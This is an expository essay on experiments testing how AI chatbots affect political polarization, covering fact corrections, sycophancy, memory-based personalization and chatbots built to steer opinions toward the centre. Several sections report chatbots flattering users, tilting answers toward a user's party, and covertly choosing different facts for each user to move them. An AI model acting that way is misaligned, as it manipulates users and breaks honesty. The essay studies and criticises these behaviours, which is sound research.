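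The AI-written warnings worked as well without additional human review as with it, although experts had first refined the instructions. Writing a correction therefore takes little human effort, but getting people to read it may be harder. The researchers recruited their participants, whereas outside a study, someone who believes a rumour has little reason to ask for a rebuttal. The most realistic opportunity to correct a rumour comes when someone asks an assistant for help defending it, but a sycophantic assistant would agree with them.

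### Facts, values and votes

A factual correction can have predictable political consequences even when it doesn't change anyone's values. Suppose a voter supports a voter-identification law only if it stops more illegal votes than legal ones. She believes that the law would stop 1,000 illegal votes and keep 300 eligible people from voting. An assistant then shows her audits that put the number of illegal votes at 20. She applies the same test and now opposes the law. If thousands of voters reason as she does, the law will lose support, and the party that backs it will predictably object to the assistant.

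False beliefs may also be more common on one side. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, Democrats made up 39 percent of the people who described a conspiracy theory they believed and 52 percent of those who did not. An assistant that corrected every such belief in this sample would therefore correct proportionately more Republicans, even if it treated every user the same way. The balance could differ for other false beliefs.

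Facts also make AI effective at changing votes. Costello and colleagues cite experiments around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. An assistant that made only true statements could therefore still help one candidate by choosing which ones to include.

Corrections can change feelings as well. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that such conversations also improved opinions of Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable view. Few people would regret that change, but it shows that an assistant can alter how someone feels about a group by disputing a factual claim. Corrections therefore leave values alone only in the narrow sense that an assistant can correct an error without telling people what to value. It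 can't promise that their politics will stay the same, so the question of who should decide what counts as a fact is also political.

### What developers should do

Developers don't need to give an assistant a hidden persuasive aim for it to correct false beliefs. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, the AI was about as effective when it only tried to inform, and when participants knew that it would try to persuade them. People might reasonably object to a program that tries to change their minds without being asked, but these results weaken that objection. When a user asks about a rumour, an assistant can give specific evidence, and when a user asks what the other party wants, it can report what that party's voters say in surveys.

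The case for making warmer feelings a goal in themselves is weaker. Warmer feelings may improve friendships and workplaces, but the "exhausted majority" message made people both less hostile and more tolerant of undemocratic practices. A developer who judged an assistant only by the thermometer gap would have rated that message among the best.

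## What ordinary AI assistants do to their users' views

Most users of AI assistants talk with one that nobody has instructed to reduce polarization. Such an assistant could still make its users' views more alike by giving them all much the same facts, or less alike by telling each user what they want to hear. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, partly because they have studied different things: the answers assistants give, the decisions people make afterward, and what people post online.

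### The argument that assistants favour experts

The philosopher Dan Williams made the hopeful case in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", a March 2026 essay. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and gatekeepers to the general public, and that large language models are shifting it back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits Williams with calling this effect "technocratising". According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the essay compares AI chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for citizens to understand from their own experience, so he wanted these bureaus to gather the facts scientifically and explain them.

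Part of the argument is commercial. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper quotes Williams's reasoning that AI companies hope to profit by offering everyone expert-level intelligence. Partisan or false answers would make that product worse and could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Williams also thinks people resent being corrected by human experts, who can seem condescending, whereas language models "deliver expert opinion without such status threats" (quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, a 2026 British political blog post).

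The experiments on conspiracy beliefs somewhat support the idea that people accept facts from AI. They support the point about status less strongly, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants believed they were talking with a human expert. But the supposed expert was a chatbot with a chatbot's patience, so real experts might do worse.

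Williams accepts that assistants flatter people and adapt to them, but expects them to remain more reliable than the media people would otherwise turn to. Assistants could be more reliable without making anyone more moderate. From Arse to Elbow uses climate change to point out that expert consensus is not the same as moderate opinion. Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how sure they are that humans are warming the planet, and nearly all climate scientists answer 7. An assistant that persuades a user at 4 to agree with the scientists moves that user from the middle of the scale to one end.

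### A test with simulated users

Later that March, John Burn-Murdoch tested a related idea for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of responses about policies and social beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study, an American voter survey. He found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled toward the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines.

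The users in these conversations were language models, not people. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Burn-Murdoch told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on the survey data. They then discussed political subjects with each chatbot. He calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80 percent from the user's starting position and 20 percent from the chatbot's response.

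If that description is right, much of the convergence comes from the arithmetic, because any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will shrink every gap between users by 20 percent. Suppose two users start at 1 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and the chatbot's answer to both is 3. The formula moves them to 1.4 and 6.2, so the gap between them falls from 6 to 4.8. It would fall by the same amount if the chatbot took the most extreme position and answered 1 to both.

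The simulation can still show whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user, and by how much. The formula multiplies the gap between two users by

0.8 + 0.2 × s

where s is how far the chatbot's answer moves when the user's position moves by one point. If the chatbot ignores the user's position, s is 0. If it mirrors each user exactly, s is 1 and the gap stays the same. The gap grows only if s is above 1, which means that the chatbot exaggerates the differences between its users. Burn-Murdoch found that hardliners on both sides still moved toward the centre on average when the chatbots knew their leanings. This suggests that the chatbots flattered their users too little to cancel the convergence.

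That finding covers only what chatbots write, so the 20 percent weight for how much people listen to them is an assumption. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch took the weight from an experiment with chatbots instructed to persuade, which is weak evidence about chatbots without that instruction. He also doubts that a language model can stand in for a person, because models tend to agree with whatever they are told.

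The word "moderate" also depends on how the survey scale is built. From Arse to Elbow concluded, after a social media exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, a nudge "away from the extreme left" could mean moving an Obama supporter toward the Republican Party.

### Decisions after a conversation

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's decisions, in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares or how much prize money to take from a winner and give to a loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o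 or GPT-5.2 before making their final choice, and for others they went straight to the final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62 percent of the arguments it gave were on the participant's side. Yet it brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices on a task vary). The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically significant in only ten. In one task, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, there was some statistical evidence that the gap widened.

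Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. About 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 percent thought that a sycophantic chatbot would increase polarization. Only 10 percent predicted that the chatbot would reduce polarization as much as it did. The experts were predicting a slightly different version of the measure, on which the gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations, less than the headline figure.

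For some decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The share of arguments supporting that choice rose to 77 percent, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Choices ended up about as far apart as they were without a chatbot, but no further. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect better than flattering language did, so a chatbot that praises its user and then raises a good objection may do little harm.

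Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a biased chatbot can bring people together because people tend to overlook the considerations against their own leaning, so the few that the chatbot mentions carry more weight. Extra time to think can't be the whole explanation, because both chatbots gave people that time and only the ordinary one narrowed the gap. The chatbot also wasn't merely confusing people, because they made fewer errors on tasks with correct answers.

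Most of these decisions didn't involve party loyalty. In the task closest to politics, people considered a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 percent inflation. They probably hadn't argued about it before, and they could change their minds without letting down their friends.

### Political attitudes and political comments

Ordinary assistants seem to change users' views less on contested political issues. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied four highly polarized issues and, according to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, while models that were explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes shifted them. So the narrowing on economic decisions may not carry over to the disputes that divide parties, but talking with a standard model didn't make those disputes worse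 either.

By contrast, the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues found that comments became more partisan but less hostile after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The partisan shift was large enough to move the median author on each side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. Toxicity fell enough to make a median comment less toxic than about 80 percent of comments.

To estimate which comments people had written with AI help, Wang and colleagues looked at each comment's length, its use of passive verbs, a score for how likely it was to be human-written, and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model. Models tend to generate likely words, so text with low perplexity is more likely to come from one.

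Polarization increased mostly among people who rarely commented, and their comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Wang and colleagues found that AI-assisted replies moved away from the writer's usual position and toward that of the post they answered. This made replies to the writer's own side more partisan and replies to opponents milder. The first effect was much stronger, so overall the two sides moved apart. This is an unusual kind of sycophancy because it flatters the person who wrote the post rather than the person using the assistant.

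None of these signs can prove that a particular comment came from an AI, because a careful human writer may also produce long, predictable sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are unlikely to create the overall pattern across millions of comments, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But if the method mistakes polite people for AI much more often than it does people who swear, AI-assisted comments would look more civil even if AI had changed nobody's tone. The method may also count some AI-written comments as human, which could explain part of the improvement in civility among "human" comments.

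The timing is another difficulty. ChatGPT appeared three weeks after the American midterm elections, and everyone in the forum gained access to it at once. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that make the elections or a general trend on Reddit unlikely explanations, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other change. Comments are also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone who accepts a fluent draft may post a stronger opinion than they hold.

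### What an assistant remembers about its user

The chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had only the information participants gave them in that conversation. Many assistants now also draw on earlier conversations through a feature called memory. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a test of how memory affects political answers.

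The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, and ran the test in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, such as where the Senate candidates stood on corruption or how tariffs had affected the country. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the difference between the two answers without memory showed how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory was on.

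On the seven-point scale, answers with memory differed from answers without it by only about 0.1 points more than chance would explain. On average, memory tilted answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't tell ChatGPT, so any adjustment had to come from earlier conversations.

A user would have trouble noticing this tilt. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and neither the sources nor the tone changed much. The tilt seems to come from which points an answer emphasizes. A Democrat and a Republican might both get accurate answers about tariffs, but one answer might say more about prices and the other more about factories.

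CITP calls these results preliminary. Personalization could have a somewhat larger effect than they show, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off, so the comparison answers weren't fully impersonal. It could also matter less than the ratings suggest, since nobody measured whether the tilted answers changed what users thought or how they voted.

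Researchers at MIT and Penn State University found a similar tendency in two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. Personalization often made the model more agreeable or more likely to mirror the person's point of view. Most earlier studies of sycophancy used isolated questions in a laboratory, where personalization couldn't have this effect.

### How all of these results could be true

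Suppose a tenant leans toward rent control and can think of four arguments for it and one against. She asks an assistant for advice and mentions which way she is leaning. It gives her three arguments for rent control and two against, close to the mix in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. She already knew the three in favour, but the two against are new to her. She now knows four arguments for and three against, so she becomes less sure, even though the assistant mostly argued for her side.

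A more sycophantic assistant might have repeated her four arguments and added only the objection she already knew, and her view would not have changed. It also would not have changed if she had followed the rent control debate for years and already heard every argument. This may be why standard models changed people's economic decisions but not their attitudes on the polarized issues that Rathje and colleagues studied, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

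The next day she sees a forum post in which someone demands a rent freeze in every city, and she asks the assistant to help her write a supportive reply. It drafts a courteous comment endorsing the freeze, and she posts it. A survey would now accurately record her as more moderate than she was at the start of the week, while a study of the forum would just as accurately record her as more radical and more polite. The assistant gave her new arguments when she asked for advice, but it had no reason to do so when she asked for help agreeing with someone.

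Memory could also gradually change the advice. If the assistant has learned that she organizes tenants' meetings, it may give a little more space to arguments for rent control. The tilt CITP measured is small, and it can't simply be subtracted from the narrowing in the decision experiment, because the tilt is a change in the slant of answers and the narrowing is a change in what people chose. It is also unclear whether the tilt grows as an assistant learns more about someone.

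Burn-Murdoch's result also fits if we read it as describing the answers chatbots give. A chatbot can take a more moderate position than most partisans, adjust it slightly for each of them, and still have little influence on people who have already made up their minds.

An experiment could connect these findings by randomly switching memory on or off in people's own accounts for several months and surveying their political attitudes before and after. The Princeton researchers have shown that people will let a study run through their accounts. Without such an experiment, the evidence gives developers little reason to think that an ordinary assistant is rapidly dividing its users. Developers still have a fairly good reason to make sure the assistant mentions the arguments against a user's leaning, even when it agrees with the user.

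### Whether assistants will become more flattering

These studies describe assistants as companies have built them so far. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel argue that business pressures will change these assistants. They point out that the most encouraging results come from chatbots designed to challenge people with evidence, and that a company that depends on keeping users engaged has little reason to offer such a chatbot. OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and within six weeks they were generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers. Brady and Finkel argue that this promise does not address the problem, because a company that earns more when people stay longer will tend to favour designs that keep them there, and people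 like to have their views confirmed.

This is the opposite of Williams's prediction about incentives, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers some evidence about which is right. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

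Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were more satisfied with a chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them than with one that did neither. The two findings are compatible if people dislike being contradicted but also find constant praise tiresome. Companies would then have a reason to keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now. People's decisions moved closer together at roughly that level of agreeableness.

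But a rating given after a three-minute conversation doesn't show what will keep someone coming back for a year. The 54 models also answered standard messages without any information about the user, so the comparison would miss any flattery that develops as an assistant gathers information about the person using it.

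## Chatbots designed to moderate opinions or reduce hostility

Ordinary assistants sometimes bring people's views closer together without being designed to. Researchers have also built chatbots specifically to reduce polarization. Some try to move people's opinions on a policy toward the middle, which would reduce issue polarization. Others try to make people feel warmer toward those who disagree with them, which would reduce affective polarization. A conversation can reduce one kind without reducing the other. In one pair of experiments, a blunt chatbot made people's opinions less extreme, but they felt colder toward their opponents than a control group did after chatting about firefighters.

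### Arguing people toward the middle

Walter used the simplest form of the midpoint target. In the first experiment, in December 2024, 811 Americans talked for up to six minutes with one of two GPT-4o chatbots. The persuasive chatbot talked with 393 of them and was instructed to bring them to option 4, keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level. If people at either end of the scale refused to go that far, it was to try to move them one step. The other 418, the control group, talked with a chatbot that Walter calls "neutral", although it was instructed to validate their opinions and keep them from changing their minds.

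The persuasive chatbot had one list of arguments for people who wanted less aid and another for people who wanted more. It could tell the first group that American aid had cost only about 0.35 percent of a year's economic output, and the second that the United States had already provided about $175 billion, money that could have gone to roads and schools. The arguments had passed a fact-check, but many of them weren't arguments for the current level of aid. The $175 billion figure is a reason to spend less, whatever the government is spending now, and the chatbot used it only with people for whom wanting less aid meant moving toward the middle.

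About 33 percent of the people who talked with this chatbot moved closer to option 4, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Most people (62 percent) kept their original answer. The average distance from option 4 fell by 0.39 points more than in the control group. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points, which seems to mean about a fifth of the starting distance. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58. An effect remained in the disguised follow-up survey a month later.

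The control chatbot doesn't seem to have made many people's views more extreme, since only 7 percent of the control group moved away from the middle. But it may have kept some people from moderating their views as they would have after an even-handed conversation. That would make the persuasive chatbot look more effective than it was.

In the second experiment, in August 2025, 838 people gave their views on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some talked with a chatbot that again argued for the middle. Others talked with a participant from the opposite side, who could earn a $1 bonus for changing the other person's mind and was told not to reveal this goal. A third group read the ten arguments that the human persuaders had received, five for each side.

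The average distance from the middle fell by 0.14 points after the chatbot, 0.10 after the human persuader and 0.24 after the text. Walter summarises the effect as roughly 10 percentage points for all three. The fall after human persuasion wasn't statistically significant, and chance could easily explain the differences between the three and part of each fall. There is no sign that a conversation with GPT-4o did better than a page of text.

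The conversation may have added so little because it gave people little new information. People moved further if they said they had learned something new and trusted the source, but enjoying the conversation made no difference. The chatbot used more arguments than the human persuaders (typically five per conversation, compared with three), and people who heard more arguments from it moved less. Walter suspects that the extra arguments added little information. But stubborn people may have drawn more arguments out of the chatbot, in which case the extra arguments did no harm.

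The result for the text matters to developers because its readers saw the arguments on both sides. If showing people both sides moderates their opinions as well as steering each person toward a target does, an assistant could moderate opinions without having a target.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

A chatbot can also ask people to examine their own reasons. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments on this approach with 5,000 participants. The chatbot used what the paper calls Socratic dialogue, asking users to state the arguments for their position.

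*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) appears to be the registered plan for these experiments. In the first, 1,500 people would say whether Americans with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. One group would answer open-ended questions from a chatbot that gave no opinion of its own. The other groups would write a paragraph alone, discuss their emotions with a chatbot, have a chatbot correct their grammar, or wait two minutes. These comparisons are more informative than Walter's because they can separate the effect of the questions from the effects of writing, calming down or using AI.

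People with extreme positions on the gun question became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after writing alone, discussing their emotions or having their grammar corrected. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost participants something. Walter had looked for similar changes in behaviour and found none. In the immigration experiment, people in all three groups gave an opponent between 20 and 25 cents of a $1 bonus.

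The plan's first goal was to improve people's arguments, but according to the paper's analysis of the conversations, people considered more perspectives without arguing any better. Considering more perspectives seems to have moderated their views, which is closer to productive disagreement than a shift caused by flattery or fatigue would be. But the moderation was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views at the start, were easily swayed by political leaders and rarely talked with the other party. Some of them may have recognized doubts they already had, and others may have backed down because a program kept questioning them.

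The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties had agreed most to begin with. It was still present a month later in some cases but not others, and it barely spread to issues people hadn't discussed. The method is already used outside research. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that a platform that engages users in Socratic dialogue became part of city proceedings in Washington, D.C., in July 2025.

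A chatbot that only asks questions does not argue for a position, but the researchers still aimed to moderate opinions. One of the two main outcomes in Braley's plan was how far people moved from an extreme toward the middle. By this measure, a participant who thought carefully and moved from a mild opinion to a strong one would not have counted as a success.

### Changing how people feel about opponents

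Walter's Ukraine chatbot didn't make users like their opponents any more than the control chatbot did, although users said they understood their opponents better. Other researchers have tried to change how people feel about their opponents through the chatbot's manner, its apparent political identity, or the task it gives the user.

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, compared different chatbot styles in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

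Both versions moderated opinions by nearly the same amount, 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt one and 0.27 for the one that listened, so the arguments seem to have changed opinions regardless of style. Style did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them on the issue. On a feeling thermometer, they warmed toward such people by 0.23 standard deviations more after the listening chatbot than after the chat about firefighters, and by 0.55 more than after the blunt chatbot. Participants who used the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk with someone who disagreed than those who used the blunt one.

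Participants who talked with the listening chatbot also wrote more receptively during the conversation. But in the next task, when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than anyone else. Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the conversation, so they can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted longer than the receptiveness.

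Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's apparent party separately from its opinion. The two are usually linked, since a Republican who meets a Democrat normally expects to disagree. A chatbot that posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with the participant raised warmth toward that party by 4.27 points, compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. A chatbot that posed as a supporter of the other party and disagreed also seemed to raise warmth slightly, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

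People's own opinions didn't change, but after talking with the agreeing opponent, they placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view on a 100-point scale. Their new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, since the researchers had invented the agreeing opponent and didn't compare the estimates with what that party's voters believed. If a Democrat who wants to ban assault rifles talks with an imaginary Republican who agrees, she may come away thinking that more Republicans support a ban than actually do.

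### Meeting a typical opponent

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by telling the chatbot to represent a typical member of the other party. They ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans in total.

The researchers first measured how much people dislike talking with the other side. Participants repeatedly chose between talking about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a set time, which the researchers adjusted until the two options seemed equally bad. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when their opponent was human, and 5.06 minutes when a chatbot played the opponent. People would therefore be easier to recruit for a conversation with a chatbot, but they would still find it unpleasant.

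In the second study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking such a chatbot what the other party thought about environmental policy. Their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points on the 100-point thermometer. Their estimates of its views also became more accurate, and the people whose estimates improved most tended to warm most. The study had no control group, so some of the 4.3-point rise may have come from participants answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

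The chatbots exaggerated the differences between the parties. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly products, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Democratic chatbot scored 4.58. The Republican chatbot still made Democrats' estimates more accurate, because they had started out believing that the average Republican opposed such products. Republicans' estimates improved less because they already had a better idea of what Democrats thought. A person who already knew the other party's views well could end up worse informed after talking with a chatbot that exaggerated them. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating the chatbots against real survey data, which should reduce this risk.

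The third study did have control groups. Democrats who talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, while those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders rated them at about 17. But after the researchers removed people who switched browser tabs too often or failed other checks, only 198 remained in the political group, compared with 244 and 237 in the control groups. If the groups were about equal at the start, more people dropped out of the political conversation, and those who left may have been the ones who liked Republicans least.

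This is probably not the whole explanation, because the fifth study accounted for people's earlier feelings and found a similar effect. Among 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points compared with the chat about pets. A week later, the difference was 1.03 points, which could be due to chance. An analysis based on people's rank order rather than their scores suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. When this follow-up was combined with one from the third study, there was still a small effect, mainly among the strongest partisans.

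The fourth study has the most practical result. In it, 1,069 people talked about immigration with a chatbot representing the other party or about pets with an ordinary one. They then chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real political opponent or thinking about death, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked about pets, 61 percent chose the conversation, compared with 67 percent of those who had talked about immigration. A short-lived effect can still be useful if it lasts long enough for people to start a conversation with a real person, though the study doesn't show whether those conversations went well.

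### How the format can change the result

Teachers often ask students to argue for a position they oppose, and classroom experiments suggest that this makes opinions less polarized. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. Some of the 527 American participants defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it. Others played devil's advocate while the chatbot defended their real view. The chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. A small comparison group wrote essays without a chatbot.

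Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who defended their own view moderated it more than people who played devil's advocate with the chatbot. The gap between how they rated people who agreed and people who disagreed with them also shrank more. This is probably because the devil's advocates kept hearing a fluent chatbot argue for what they already believed. The devil's advocates also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had played devil's advocate in an essay. They did better in a cooperative discussion than in a debate, while tone made little difference for people defending their own view.

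The more effective format may have weakened support for democratic norms. People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended with support 0.35 standard deviations lower than people who defended theirs in an essay. This is weak evidence of harm, because only 58 people wrote essays of either kind, and 44 percent of participants began with the highest possible score, so their scores could fall but not rise. Still, larger experiments had already found only a weak link between warmer feelings and better democratic attitudes, and this result is another reason not to assume that the first brings the second.

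Two weeks later, 350 participants returned and discussed a different issue. Those who had defended their own view in the first session began the second with their ratings of the two sides as far apart as before. Their warmth toward people who disagreed with them about postal voting didn't extend to people who disagreed with them about the war in Ukraine. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives. That last finding needs a larger test, because it came from an exploratory analysis and a third of the participants had dropped out.

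### Durability, controls and samples

The trials are hard to rank because they compared their chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Participants | Main comparison | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | 811 | Chatbot that validated people's views | One month: effect on opinions remained |
| Walter, immigration | 838 | Human persuaders and text | None |
| *Beyond argumentation* | 5,000 | Writing alone and other chatbots | One month: mixed |
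| Hruschka and Appel | 1,035 | Chat about firefighters | None |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,983 | Agreeing chatbot from the person's own party | Four weeks or more: almost all effects gone |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 3,960 in five studies | Chat about pets, in three studies | One week: most of the warmth gone |
| Zhu and colleagues | 527 | Essay without a chatbot | Two weeks: no carry-over of warmth to a new issue |

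An agreeable chat with a member of one's own party may make people more partisan, so some of the difference Kim and colleagues found could come from this effect on their comparison group. The experiments that used chats about firefighters and pets as the comparison don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the political conversation itself improved people's feelings.

Changes in opinion seem to have lasted longer than changes in feeling, possibly because people can remember a fact about the cost of aid, while each day's news gives them new reasons to dislike the other party. But the evidence that changes in opinion last comes mainly from a single issue, and the Stanford results were mixed. Nobody has shown that repeated conversations change feelings for long, although several of the researchers hope they would.

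Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Walter argues that this can't explain the Ukraine result, because the effect was about three times as large as the average bias of this kind in economic experiments and persisted in the disguised follow-up. Kim and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, and treat the immediate effects as an upper limit on lasting change.

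All of the participants were in the United States, and most take online surveys for money. Zhu and colleagues discarded 27 percent of completed first sessions for poor quality, which suggests that some of these people pay little attention. Volunteers might pay more attention, but they would probably also be more open-minded than the partisans it is most important to reach.

Hruschka and Appel picked four issues on which they thought moderation was a legitimate goal. They would not want a chatbot to reduce polarization when one side holds racist or sexist views, or when a minority is demanding equal rights. So we can't tell from their results what would happen in the disputes where the midpoint is most likely to be the wrong target.

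### Is it a success if people like their own side less?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a chatbot that shared the participant's party but disagreed with them narrowed the gap between participants' feeling-thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party. About three-quarters of the reduction came from a 2.28-point drop in warmth toward their own party. The effect appeared among Democrats but wasn't statistically significant among Republicans.

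Liking one's own party less could sometimes be healthy. Suppose a party member has private doubts about her party's candidate and assumes every other member is enthusiastic. If she learns many of them share her doubts, she may like the party a little less, but she may also speak up at the next meeting, and the party would then hear an objection it might otherwise have missed.

The experiment doesn't show that anything like this happened. The dissenting ally and the agreeable opponent were both imaginary, so participants learned nothing about how many real members of their party disagreed with them. Feeling less warmly toward their own side may make people slightly less inclined to favour it, but it gives them no new reason to trust the other side.

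It may also last longer than the warmth. At the follow-up, only one effect remained: people who had talked with the disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their view than the comparison group did. They had also been the least satisfied with their conversation. If an assistant had this effect on millions of people, many voters might come to feel they belong in neither party, and a developer measuring only the thermometer gap would record an improvement.

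Feeling less warmly toward one's own party should not count as reduced hostility. Weakening party loyalty is a separate and more controversial goal, and a developer who has it should say so. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting feeling thermometer ratings for each party as well as the gap between them.

### Persuasion toward the centre without the user's knowledge

Suppose a married couple disagree about American aid to Ukraine, and each talks with Walter's chatbot. The husband, who wants to end the aid, learns that it costs a tiny share of the economy. The wife, who wants to increase it, learns that it has already cost $175 billion. When they compare notes, they find that the chatbot told him the aid was cheap and told her it was expensive.

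Neither statement was false, and the chatbot hadn't hidden its opinion, because its instructions told it to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. But the couple didn't know that it had chosen its facts according to where each of them stood, and would have argued the opposite to each if their views had been swapped. If they found out, they would have good reason to trust it less.

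Researchers have a reason to hide such aims, because people who know an experiment's purpose may change their answers. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were helping to collect data for training AI, and explained the real purpose at the end. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to an assistant with a billion users, and its developer is unlikely to send everyone an explanation afterward.

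There is still a case for moderating people's opinions without telling them. Every answer influences its reader, and a push toward the centre may seem safer than a push toward an extreme. Walter describes tools that reduce polarization as contributing to a public good, because extreme division makes compromise difficult. If people avoided any chatbot that announced this aim, the most hostile partisans would never use one, and their hostility would continue to affect everyone else.

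But hidden persuasion takes advantage of users' trust. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people were more open to opposing views when AI presented them, partly because they believed AI has no intent to persuade. A developer who secretly designed an assistant to move users toward a political position would be relying on that belief while making it false. Users also couldn't object to a position they didn't know the assistant was promoting, even if the developer had misjudged where the political centre was.

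Chatbots may not need to hide their aim. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI was about as effective when people knew it would try to change their minds. None of the trials on polarization compared an open aim with a hidden one, so people might resist more if the stated aim were political. But the text in Walter's immigration experiment did at least as well as the chatbot, and it showed every reader the same arguments, so the couple at dinner would have found that they had read the same thing.

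It also matters what the user has agreed to. Walter suggests that public institutions such as the Library of Congress could offer chatbots that reduce polarization. Someone who opens a program labelled "practise talking with the other side" has agreed to have their views challenged, unlike someone who asks a general assistant to summarise the news from Ukraine. Participants in the Stanford experiments felt equally in control whichever chatbot they used, but that isn't enough, because people who don't notice an influence would also say they felt in control.

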